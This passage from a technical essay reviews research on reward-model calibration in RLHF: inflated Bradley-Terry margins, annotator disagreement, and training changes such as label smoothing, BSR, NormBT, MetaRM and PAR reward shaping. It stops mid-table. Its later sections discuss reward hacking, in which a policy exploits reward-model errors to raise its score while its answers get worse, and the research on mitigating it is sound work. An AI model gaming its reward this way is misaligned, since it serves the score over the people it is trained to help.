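Good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on the best of several responses. Thies and colleagues give an example with three items whose six orderings are equally likely. A model that assigns probability 1/3 to each of two opposite orderings and 1/12 to each of the other four gets every pairwise probability right, at 50%. But it gives the middle item of those two orderings a 1/6 chance of ranking first, when the true probability is 1/3.

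They also found a related problem in real rankings of political parties and films. A method that predicted each pairwise preference separately was well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when they converted its predictions into a single strength per item, as Bradley-Terry requires. Since RLHF also gives each response a single score, something similar could happen to reward models, though the paper didn't test this and leaves the effect of miscalibration on language-model training to future work.

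### Earlier and other tests with single labels

The evidence most favourable to reward models' calibration dates from 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plotted the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models against the margin m between the two responses and compared it with σ(m). Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Both results contradict the claim that the logistic loss always produces inflated margins.

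This may be because the researchers typically trained for a single pass over the data, which gave the models little opportunity to inflate margins by memorizing individual labels. The models may still have been overconfident on the full range of pairs, since the dataset left out the weakest preferences, which probably came from the most contested pairs.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports much larger calibration errors on an earlier benchmark, RewardBench, using labels checked by GPT-4o and by people. A baseline built on the language model Qwen-2.5-32B had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%. If the ECE measures confidence in the response the model favours, at least some of the error must be overconfidence. If all of it were underconfidence, the model's average confidence would be about 43%, but confidence in the favoured one of two responses can't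 fall below 50%. The paper grouped its ratings into bad, normal and good before computing the error, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those from Bradley-Terry models.

Some calibration tests can't detect inflated margins because they rescale the margins first. *WildReward* (2026) concludes that its reward models are well calibrated on pairs, but it first fits two numbers, a and b, on half the test data so that σ(a × margin + b) matches the observed accuracy. If every margin were five times too large, the fit would set a to about 0.2 and the remaining error would still be small. Temperature scaling makes a similar correction with one number. For a Bradley-Terry model, a fitted value of a below 1 means the margins are too large.

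### Pairs with several annotators

Repeated labels on the same pair allow a more direct test. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations for MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). After setting aside pairs where annotators had only slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

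The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Hallucinations and other errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers attribute most disagreement to individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, which counts against robust-training methods that treat dissenting labels as noise. Sorting the pairs required judgment, though, and the three authors who did it agreed with each other only moderately.

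They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority vote on each pair or every annotator's label separately. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the response it favoured on held-out pairs. The last row, from a follow-up experiment with the same setup, gives the models' accuracy against all annotators' labels.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
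|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators strongly disagreed | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

The last two rows show that the models were overconfident with majority votes, since average confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.9 points on MultiPref and 4.2 points on HelpSteer2. With all the labels, the difference was −0.1 points on MultiPref and 1.0 points on HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't explain how tied labels affect accuracy, and with about 500 test pairs per dataset, a difference of a few points could be chance. Still, the result fits the theory, because majority votes hide the dissent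 that would limit the margins.

Using every label corrected the average confidence but didn't help the models distinguish contested pairs from clear ones. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels implied 66.9% on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice and 66.3% on pairs where annotators disagreed. It was therefore underconfident about the clear pairs and probably overconfident about many contested ones, and the two errors cancelled in the average. The majority-vote model implied 79.8% on the contested pairs, although at most three of four annotators can agree when one dissents. (Some of these pairs would show more than 75% agreement in a larger group, since a single dissenter among four can be a matter of luck.)

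Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small margins identify pairs with strong disagreement. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

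These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A plot of accuracy against margin pools many pairs with similar margins, and the average may be right even if each group mixes pairs on which annotators are unanimous with pairs on which they split evenly. Anthropic collected one label per pair, so its test couldn't have revealed the mixture.

### Matching the distribution of annotators

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted ensemble of reward models in which each model votes for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is meant to be pairwise calibrated, which means that for each pair of responses, the weighted share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

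The average share of annotators who sided with the majority was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. It was 76% in PersonalLLM, which used automated scores instead of annotators. These shares exaggerate agreement because each pair had so few annotators. Four people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%, which is higher than MultiPref's 63%, so the MultiPref figure presumably counts ties as split votes. The Reddit pairs had about 7.6 annotators each, and eight people choosing at random would produce an average majority of only 64%, so agreement on the summaries was well above chance.

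A small number of annotators also creates an error that no model can remove. Halpern and colleagues prove that even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has a positive expected squared error when it is measured against a sample of annotators instead of the population. For a pair with 60% agreement and four annotators, this error is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06.

They trained ensembles of up to eight models, each starting from Llama-3-8B, and compared them with an ideal single model that always votes with the majority. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to beat this ideal model on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

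A single Bradley-Terry model could still be well calibrated. The test ignores margins, so it counts a single model as 100% for one response even if the model's margin of 0.41 correctly implies 60% agreement. The researchers defend this choice partly by arguing that the order of rewards largely determines how the trained policy behaves. That is reasonable when β is very small, but at β = 1 the size of the margins matters too.

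### Good responses and late training

The standard tests rarely measure the margins between two good responses, although the variety of a policy's outputs depends on them. Thies and colleagues excluded the Ties category of *RewardBench 2* because its prompts have several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* scores this category partly by whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. The stated reason is that RLHF should favor correctness more strongly than it reduces diversity among correct answers. But multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves this score unchanged. A reward model could pass with correct answers 3 points apart, which at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of the highest-scoring correct answer over the lowest-scoring one by about 400.

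The Anthropic paper found that accuracy falls when both responses score above a threshold, and falls further as the threshold rises. It gives three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset contains few of them, and their scores are closer together. Only the first two would suggest that the reward model is worse on good responses, since even a calibrated model should be less accurate when scores are close. A calibration plot restricted to high-scoring pairs would help separate these explanations.

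Training the policy also changes which responses the reward model scores. The Anthropic researchers trusted their calibration only within the range of scores they had tested, and they found significant robustness failures as training pushed the policy toward much higher scores. An ECE computed on ordinary responses could easily miss the cause of such failures. Suppose 1% of test pairs have a margin of 3 when people are evenly split. Those pairs add only about 0.0045 to the ECE, but at β = 1 the optimal policy favours the overrated responses by an extra factor of 20. Training therefore makes these responses more common than they were in the test data.

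None of these studies collected repeated labels on pairs sampled from a policy late in training. A developer could save policies at several stages, sample two high-scoring responses to each prompt, and ask perhaps 20 people to compare them. Averaging the signed difference between σ(m) and the share of votes over many pairs at each stage would show whether margins among good responses become more inflated as training continues.

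## Experiments that change how the reward model is trained

Most experiments on reward-model training measure how often the model ranks two responses correctly. Some also measure how good a policy's answers are after it is trained against the reward model. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so a new loss can improve accuracy while leaving the reward model just as overconfident or making it more so.

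### Preference strength estimated from ten reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which preference labels can be trusted. They used Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and held out a tenth for validation. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, starting each from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the ten models.

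The strengths varied widely. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses are reasonable clarifying questions. The average margin was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. In another pair, one response refuses to give a singer's home address and the other claims to provide it. The average margin there was 9.16, which implies 99.99% agreement. Neither value looks absurd, and the first shows that the logistic loss doesn't always put a large gap between two acceptable responses. (A small gap can still matter: at β = 0.05, a margin of 0.22 multiplies the policy's odds by about 80.)

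About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average margin, meaning that the reward models on average scored the response the annotator rejected above the chosen one. The models had trained on these labels, so they had not memorized the dataset.

Wang and colleagues think these labels are probably wrong. To check, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs and sorted the pairs by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest.

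However, honest disagreement could also make a quarter of the margins negative. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response in every pair, and the reward models learn which one. A quarter of the single labels will then come from the minority, and those pairs will have negative margins even though nobody made a mistake. GPT-4's labels can't distinguish disagreement from mistakes, because GPT-4 may choose the majority's preferred response in both cases.

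In one experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the weakest tenth of the pairs and tracked the reward model's implied probabilities. Most of these probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 by about step 10,000 with the original labels, and in about half that time with the flipped labels. If the original labels on those pairs were minority votes, flipping them would raise the apparent agreement rate from 75% to 85%, and the best margin for pooled pairs from 1.10 to 1.73.

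The probabilities reached these extremes on both the training and validation pairs. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowd workers only about 63% of the time on average. Anthropic found good calibration after a single pass over its data, but 10,000 steps at 32 pairs per step is about two passes, so the two results don't contradict each other.

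The same paper describes "reward inflation", which differs from margin inflation. With longer training, the scores of chosen and rejected responses both rose, but the average difference between them stayed about the same. A shift that affects both responses equally cancels out of the tilted policy, so it does no harm by itself. But if the margins on correctly ranked and misranked pairs both grow in size, they can offset each other in the average while the implied probabilities move toward 0 and 1.

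### Label smoothing helps on one dataset and hurts on another

Wang and colleagues next divided the training pairs into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. The two weakest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models near chance. The strongest tenth produced a good model, though not the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly to almost zero while its validation loss rose, as happens when margins keep growing on data that a model can separate perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned superficial patterns from these easy pairs.

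Label smoothing substantially improved validation performance on this strongest tenth. The training loss no longer approached zero, because the smoothed loss at ε = 0.1 can't go below 0.33. Smoothing had almost no effect on a group of pairs with strengths near zero, as expected of a cap, which only restrains margins that would otherwise exceed it. The experiment measured loss and accuracy, but not whether the smoothed model's probabilities came closer to human agreement rates.

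A later test of smoothing gave the opposite result. Xie, Bai and colleagues (*When Distance Distracts*, 2026) trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of several preference datasets, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and tuned the learning rate for each baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row is their own method, NormBT, which weights each pair by how similar the two responses are in the model's representations.

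| Loss | Gemma, average | Gemma, Reasoning | Llama, average | Llama, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 72.3 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| Required margin | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Strength as a weight on the loss | 72.5 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| NormBT | 73.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

Smoothing lowered the average by 2.3 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama. Xie and colleagues argue that smoothing weakens every update, including the already weak updates on subtle pairs. That explanation fits Gemma, which lost the most accuracy on Reasoning, the category with the most subtle pairs, but not Llama, whose Reasoning accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

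The arithmetic doesn't fully support the explanation either. With ε = 0.1, smoothing subtracts 0.1 from the gradient that increases the margin in favor of the labeled response. If the model misranks a pair by 1, the gradient drops from 0.73 to 0.63, or by 14%. If it ranks the pair correctly by 1, the gradient drops from 0.27 to 0.17, or by 37%. The relative reduction is therefore larger for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

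The conflict between the two results isn't surprising, because the experiments differ in many ways. Wang and colleagues smoothed only the pairs most prone to overfitting and tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset, while Xie and colleagues smoothed every pair and tested on a separate benchmark. Smoothing may work better on easy pairs than on a whole dataset, but neither result shows whether it improves or worsens the gaps among good responses.

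### Why required margins can raise accuracy

Requiring a margin makes the reward model's gaps larger, which works against keeping the policy varied. Wang and colleagues nonetheless recommend it for almost all preference data. They set each pair's required margin equal to its estimated preference strength, so the preferred response had to outscore the other by more when the two clearly differed. Doing this across the dataset improved accuracy. On the strongest tenth of pairs alone, the gain was minor because those margins were already large, but combining required margins with label smoothing worked particularly well there.

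(The printed formula subtracts the strength outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no influence on training. They presumably put it inside, as Meta did for Llama 2.)

The gain probably occurs because a required margin changes which pairs the model learns most from. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 2, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.12. With a required margin of 3, the magnitude is 0.73, about six times as large. Pairs with large required margins therefore keep influencing the shared weights long after their gradients would otherwise have become small. Those pairs also tend to have the most reliable labels, as Meta's strength ratings for Llama 2 showed. Learning more from reliable labels should improve ranking, and the inflated margins don't reduce accuracy.

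If that is right, a developer could get the benefit without the inflation by multiplying the loss on each pair by its strength. When every label on a pair carries the same weight w, the slope of the average loss is w(σ(m) − p), which is zero at the same margin as before, log(p/(1 − p)). Xie and colleagues also tested this version. It outperformed the required-margin loss on both base models, by 1.3 points for Gemma and 0.7 for Llama, but did no better than the plain logistic loss on average.

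Xie and colleagues' required margins, taken from strength ratings in the data, lowered average accuracy by about a point on both Gemma and Llama. Accuracy on easy chat pairs rose by 0.6 points for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama, while accuracy on hard chat pairs fell by 2.9 and 2.3 points. A loss that keeps training on pairs with clear differences should produce this trade-off. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models also overfitted to noisy strength ratings.

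The version used by Wang and colleagues may also have allowed negative required margins, which would practically remove some suspected mistakes from training. One of their examples has a strength of −5.86, which would also be its required margin. At a reward margin of zero, the pull toward the annotator's choice would then be 0.003 instead of 0.5. If the method did use negative values, they weren't enough to prevent overfitting. The ordinary model and the one with required margins both scored best on the original validation labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps, but their accuracy fluctuated when GPT-4 supplied the labels. Models trained with flipped or smoothed labels were more stable on both.

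Basing the required margin on the models' own strength estimates is also circular, because those estimates come from ordinary logistic training. If the ten models are overconfident about a pair, the next model's margin must be as large as their inflated estimate before its loss on that pair falls to 0.69.

### Margins grow through the hidden states

A reward model's margins can grow because its last-layer weight vector gets longer or because the hidden states of the two responses move apart. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. The weight vector's length stayed close to its initial value of about 1, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily and came to vary more from pair to pair.

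The gradient suggests why. For one pair, the update to the last layer has size

σ(−m) × ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training the hidden states are very similar, so the second factor is small. Later the margin is large, so the first factor is small. The last layer never receives much of a push, and most of the growth has to happen in the rest of the network.

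Hong and colleagues argue that this spread in hidden-state lengths makes a reward model unreliable on unfamiliar responses. To address this, they propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which adds λ times the square of the training batch's average reward to the logistic loss.

As printed, this penalty doesn't limit margins. Suppose a batch holds a single pair, with scores of 10 and −10. The average is zero, so the penalty is zero, though the margin is 20. A pair with scores of 6 and 4 has a margin of only 2, but its average is 5, so its penalty is 25λ. Subtracting a constant from every score could satisfy the penalty while leaving all margins and the tilted policy unchanged. In the paper's gradient formula, the push on each response is proportional to that response's own reward. That would restrain extreme scores, but it is the gradient of a different penalty, one on the average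 squared reward. Hidden-state lengths still varied much less with BSR, so the method had some effect on the network, perhaps indirectly through the shared weights.

Hong and colleagues tested BSR by replacing human annotators with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and treating its preferences as the truth. They trained on 51,200 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with λ = 0.001 and four random seeds. They compared BSR with the logistic loss and three others: a hinge loss, which stops increasing a margin once it reaches a set value; a normalized loss, which divides each margin by the combined size of the two rewards; and a loss that enlarges margins by also pushing every chosen score above zero and every rejected score below it.

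The table averages results over four base models. The first column is accuracy on new pairs for familiar prompts. The other two are Kendall's τ, which measures rank correlation with ArmoRM's ordering. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| Loss | Accuracy, familiar prompts | τ, new prompts | τ, new prompts and new response models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 83.8% | 0.671 | 0.565 |
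| Hinge | 83.6% | 0.667 | 0.562 |
| Normalized | 81.0% | 0.622 | 0.495 |
| Margin-enlarging | 82.9% | 0.653 | 0.539 |
| BSR | 84.0% | 0.682 | 0.580 |

The hinge loss ranked responses about as well as the logistic loss, so capping margins on the training pairs seems to reduce accuracy only a little. Enlarging every margin made the ranking worse on all four base models. This is compatible with the gains Wang and colleagues found from required margins, because their method required a larger margin only on selected pairs.

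The normalized loss did worst. Its normalized margin can't exceed √2, so the implied probability never goes above about 80%. But doubling both scores leaves the normalized margin unchanged, so the loss doesn't limit the raw margins that would reach the policy.

The results concern only ranking and can't show which loss is best calibrated. ArmoRM always ranks a given pair of responses the same way, so the labels contain no disagreement and an infinite margin would be correct for every pair.

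Hong and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 80,000 pairs from a curated public dataset. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy, normal and hard comparisons, to compare it with the released Skywork model, which its developers had trained on the same dataset with the logistic loss.

| Model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Skywork) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
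| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The reward model trained with a stronger penalty was more accurate on hard pairs but less accurate on easy ones by nearly as much, so the overall score stayed flat. Hong and colleagues emphasize the hard pairs because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on them best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because different teams trained the two reward models.

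### Giving more weight to similar responses

Xie and colleagues were concerned about another consequence of the same gradient formula. If the reward model is equally wrong about two pairs, it gets a larger update from the pair whose responses have more distant hidden states. The hidden states of a refusal and a compliant answer are far apart, but those of a correct program and a copy with one bug are close together, so the model learns little from comparing the programs, even when it ranks them wrongly.

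For the last layer, the update is exactly proportional to the distance. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only that the distance gives an upper bound on the update, assuming that the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters. They therefore measured the gradients and found that, among pairs with similar reward margins, the gradient grew consistently with the distance. Reasoning pairs in RewardBench had the shortest distances and the smallest gradients of any category.

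NormBT multiplies the loss on each pair by

μ / ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. Training treats this weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the distances that determine the weight. The running average matters because distances drift during training. Without it, Gemma's average accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below the 72.3% of the ordinary loss.

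NormBT raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of base model and dataset. Reasoning accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Most of the additional correct answers came from pairs with small distances, as predicted.

NormBT multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight, which doesn't change the margin that minimizes that loss, so it doesn't cap margins. It could still change the gaps among good responses, because good responses often resemble each other and pairs of similar responses get more weight.

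Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its distance can help or not, depending on the labels. In the earlier one-parameter example, 60% of annotators preferred A to B, two good responses of similar quality, but the fitted model implied 68% when a tenth of the comparisons were between them. With the weighting, the A–B comparisons count for about half of the total, and the implied preference falls to 64%, closer to the true 60%. This works because the dataset records the disagreement about A and B. If each pair has one label and the model can memorize it, the extra weight only makes the model separate two similar responses faster.

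The translation experiment by Chen and colleagues is an example of the first case, because adding comparisons between nearly equal translations brought the margins between them closer to zero. Xie and colleagues didn't measure margins.

Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily, so they added a contrastive loss, which trains the reward model to separate them. GPT-4 judged policies trained against the resulting reward models to be slightly better. The method increases the distances between hidden states that Hong and colleagues blame for poor generalization. Nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

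### Policies trained against the modified reward models

None of these three groups measured the diversity of a policy's responses. Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy. They sampled up to 402 responses per prompt, kept the one their reward model scored highest, and graded it with a separate reward model. NormBT led to better responses than the other losses did. But selecting the top response depends only on the order of the scores, so this test can't detect inflated margins.

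Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO against the ordinary reward model and four modified ones, which used flipped labels, required margins, both, or required margins with smoothed labels. They smoothed labels only on pairs with negative strength, so the policy experiment didn't test smoothing on the strongest pairs, where it had helped the reward model and would restrain the largest margins.

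They also removed the KL penalty to make differences between the reward models easier to see. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the top-scoring response, so margin size can affect only the path training takes. The KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary model and the model with required margins alone, but rose steadily with the other three.

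GPT-4 judged the resulting policies on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. All four modified reward models led to clearly less harmful answers than the ordinary one, with smaller gains in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues also tracked perplexity, which reflects how predictable the text is. A policy can have a steady perplexity and still give nearly the same answer every time.

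Hong and colleagues kept the KL penalty, with β = 0.05. At that weight, a 60:40 preference multiplies the optimal policy's odds of the preferred response by about 3,300, so the policy would have little variety even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. When they had trained the reward model with BSR, ArmoRM's score for the policy kept rising. With the logistic loss, it levelled off halfway through policy training, while the reward model's own score continued to rise.

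The policy trained against the logistic reward model also diverged abruptly from the reference policy early in training, before its reward had risen much. Larger margins could explain this. The experiment used two samples per prompt, so RLOO weighted each response's gradient by its reward minus the other's, and larger margins would produce larger updates. An optimizer that rescales its steps would weaken this effect, and margins for sampled responses weren't reported, so this explanation remains a guess.

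The 8-billion-parameter test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that has GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference model's answer and corrects for length. The starting policy won 2.6% of its comparisons. Training against the Skywork reward model raised this to 8.4%, and training against the BSR model raised it to 9.0%. The paper's headline gain of 7% is the relative improvement from 8.4% to 9.0%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The difference in length was more noticeable, with the BSR policy's answers 39% shorter than the Skywork policy's.

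One experiment deliberately widened the gaps between the reward scores of a policy's own responses. Wang and colleagues observed that as training changes the policy, the reward model scores the policy's responses increasingly alike. They interpreted this as the reward model losing its ability to distinguish between responses, and proposed a method, MetaRM, to restore it.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and measure how far apart their scores are.
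2. Temporarily adjust the reward model's parameters to increase that spread.
3. Compute the logistic loss on the original human-labelled pairs with the adjusted parameters.
4. Use the resulting gradient to update the original parameters.

The procedure favours changes that both fit the human labels and spread out the scores of the new responses. Nobody labels those responses, so the method has no information about whether people would see a difference between them. If the policy already produces several equally good answers, similar scores are correct, and spreading them out creates the margins that concentrate a policy.

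The method improved the quality of the policy's outputs. After three rounds, human judges preferred its policy to an ordinary PPO policy on 67% of helpfulness comparisons, preferred the PPO policy on 5%, and rated the rest as ties. On summaries, the policy from the best round won 54% of comparisons and lost 27%. Quality declined with further training, as the win rate against the starting policy fell from 69% in the third round to 65% in the fourth on helpfulness, and from 77% in the fourth round to 69% in the fifth on summaries.

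These runs used a per-token KL penalty with weight β = 0.05 and clipped the reward scores at 0.8. If clipping kept every score between −0.8 and 0.8, two responses could still differ by 1.6, and the tilt could change their relative odds by a factor of about 80 trillion.

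## Experiments that bound or rescale the reward during policy training

The simplest correction for an overconfident reward model is temperature scaling, which requires no retraining. It divides every reward by a single number T, chosen so that σ(margin/T) best fits held-out labels. If all the margins are three times too large, T will be about 3. The tilted policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so dividing every reward by T gives the same optimal policy as multiplying β by T.

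Suppose T is 3 and β is 0.1. The calibrated rewards then produce the same policy as the original rewards would at β = 0.3. If the developer finds that policy too close to the reference policy and lowers β to 0.033, the original policy returns. Calibration still makes β easier to interpret, because at β = 1 the policy multiplies the reference odds by the human odds.

The equivalence holds at the optimum, but real training can depart from it. PPO, for example, also trains a critic, a second network that predicts the reward a response will get. Large rewards make the critic's errors larger.

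### An objection to the margin account

Developers usually tune β by looking at the results. For example, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values of β between 0.03 and 0.15 and kept the best one for each model size. Such tuning can cancel a uniform inflation of the margins, as can training to a fixed KL divergence or dividing all rewards by their overall standard deviation. When the inflation is cancelled, a narrow policy must result from the choice of β or the KL target, not from uniform overconfidence.

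This is the main objection to blaming narrow policies on inflated margins. I think it is correct for uniform inflation, but no single β can undo uneven inflation.

The table gives the optimal policy's probability of the preferred response for two hypothetical prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. One prompt is a factual question on which 90% of people prefer the right answer. The other asks for a poem, and 60% of people prefer one of the two poems.

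| Reward model | β | Right answer | Preferred poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate margins | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Both margins tripled | 1 | 99.9% | 77% |
| Both margins tripled | 3 | 90% | 60% |
| Poem margin inflated to 2.20 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Poem margin inflated to 2.20 | 1.58 | 80% | 80% |

The last row has the same average KL divergence as the first, so a developer who watched only the KL would miss that the policy now gives the wrong answer twice as often and the less popular poem half as often. Temperature scaling doesn't help either. With equal numbers of labels on the two prompts, the best T is 2, which makes the reward model imply 75% on both. Its calibration error across all labels is then zero, although it is wrong about each prompt.

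Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every MultiPref label. Its average confidence was right, so temperature scaling would have left it almost unchanged, even though it couldn't distinguish contested pairs from clear ones.

### Normalizing rewards within each prompt

GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. In its original form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes differences between prompts in how inflated the reward margins are, but it also removes real differences between prompts in how strongly people prefer one response to another.

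Suppose the sampled group contains only two distinct responses, some copies of each. After the division, the size of the training signal depends on how many copies of each there are, and not at all on the margin between them. The preferred poem at 60% agreement gets the same push as the right answer at 90%. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, outside the division, the point where reward and penalty balance is also the same for both prompts. A perfectly accurate reward model is then treated like the uneven one in the table. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it only matters when the rewards are almost identical.)

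Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, and put the KL penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate in Hugging Face's TRL library. They report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Dropping it has become more common with rule-based rewards, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. Those rewards don't come from a Bradley-Terry model, so they can't be overconfident in the sense used here. But without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps equally correct answers in their original proportions.

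### Bounding the reward with a sigmoid

The remaining experiments in this section mostly concern reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors so that its score rises while the quality of its responses falls. This is a different problem from a loss of diversity, because a policy could avoid hacking and still give everyone the same good answer.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward used in policy training should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces a response's reward r with

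σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a response sampled from the reference policy. By default they average over ten such samples. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference one. It closely resembles the win probability that Azar and colleagues proposed as a reward, except that a fitted reward model supplies the preferences.

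Subtracting r_ref determines where each response falls on the sigmoid, though without the sigmoid it wouldn't change the optimal policy, because the same value is subtracted from every reward for a prompt. If the reference scores 6 and two new responses score 6 and 7, PAR gives them 0.50 and 0.73. Without centring, they would get 0.998 and 0.999, and training would barely distinguish them. In the experiments, the uncentred sigmoid did substantially worse, and one reference sample worked about as well as ten.

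Unlike a change of β, the sigmoid shrinks some margins much more than others. A margin of 1 becomes 0.23 if the weaker response ties with the reference, but only 0.011 if the two responses score 4 and 5 points above it. Responses that all clearly beat the reference therefore become nearly tied. That could preserve variety among good responses, where overconfidence does the most damage.

As with capped training losses, though, the effect depends on β. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the margin of 0.011 multiplies the odds by about 10, whereas the original margin of 1 would have multiplied them by exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷. The margin of 0.23 still multiplies them by about 10²⁰. The bound of 1 on the reward therefore does not usefully limit how far the optimal policy can concentrate, even though the sigmoid greatly shrinks margins at the top of the scale.

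### Reward ceilings and larger KL coefficients

To test whether rewards should be bounded, Fu and colleagues first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They measured how often the judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's.

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score for the policy and improved its win rate. So did lowering the ceiling on the reward, for example by replacing any reward above 5 with 5. Fu and colleagues take both results as support for bounded rewards, but a larger KL coefficient doesn't bound the reward. At the optimum, it is equivalent to dividing every reward by ten. A ceiling of 5 instead preserves the margins between responses that score below 5 and makes all responses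 above 5 tie, so the optimal policy keeps those tied responses in their reference proportions. Both changes reduce how much the policy gains from very high scores, so these results don't establish whether bounding or rescaling was responsible for the improvement.

### PAR against other transformations

Fu and colleagues next compared PAR with seven alternatives, each trained for one epoch. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, average response lengths, and overall scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored from 0 to 10.

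| Method | Win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
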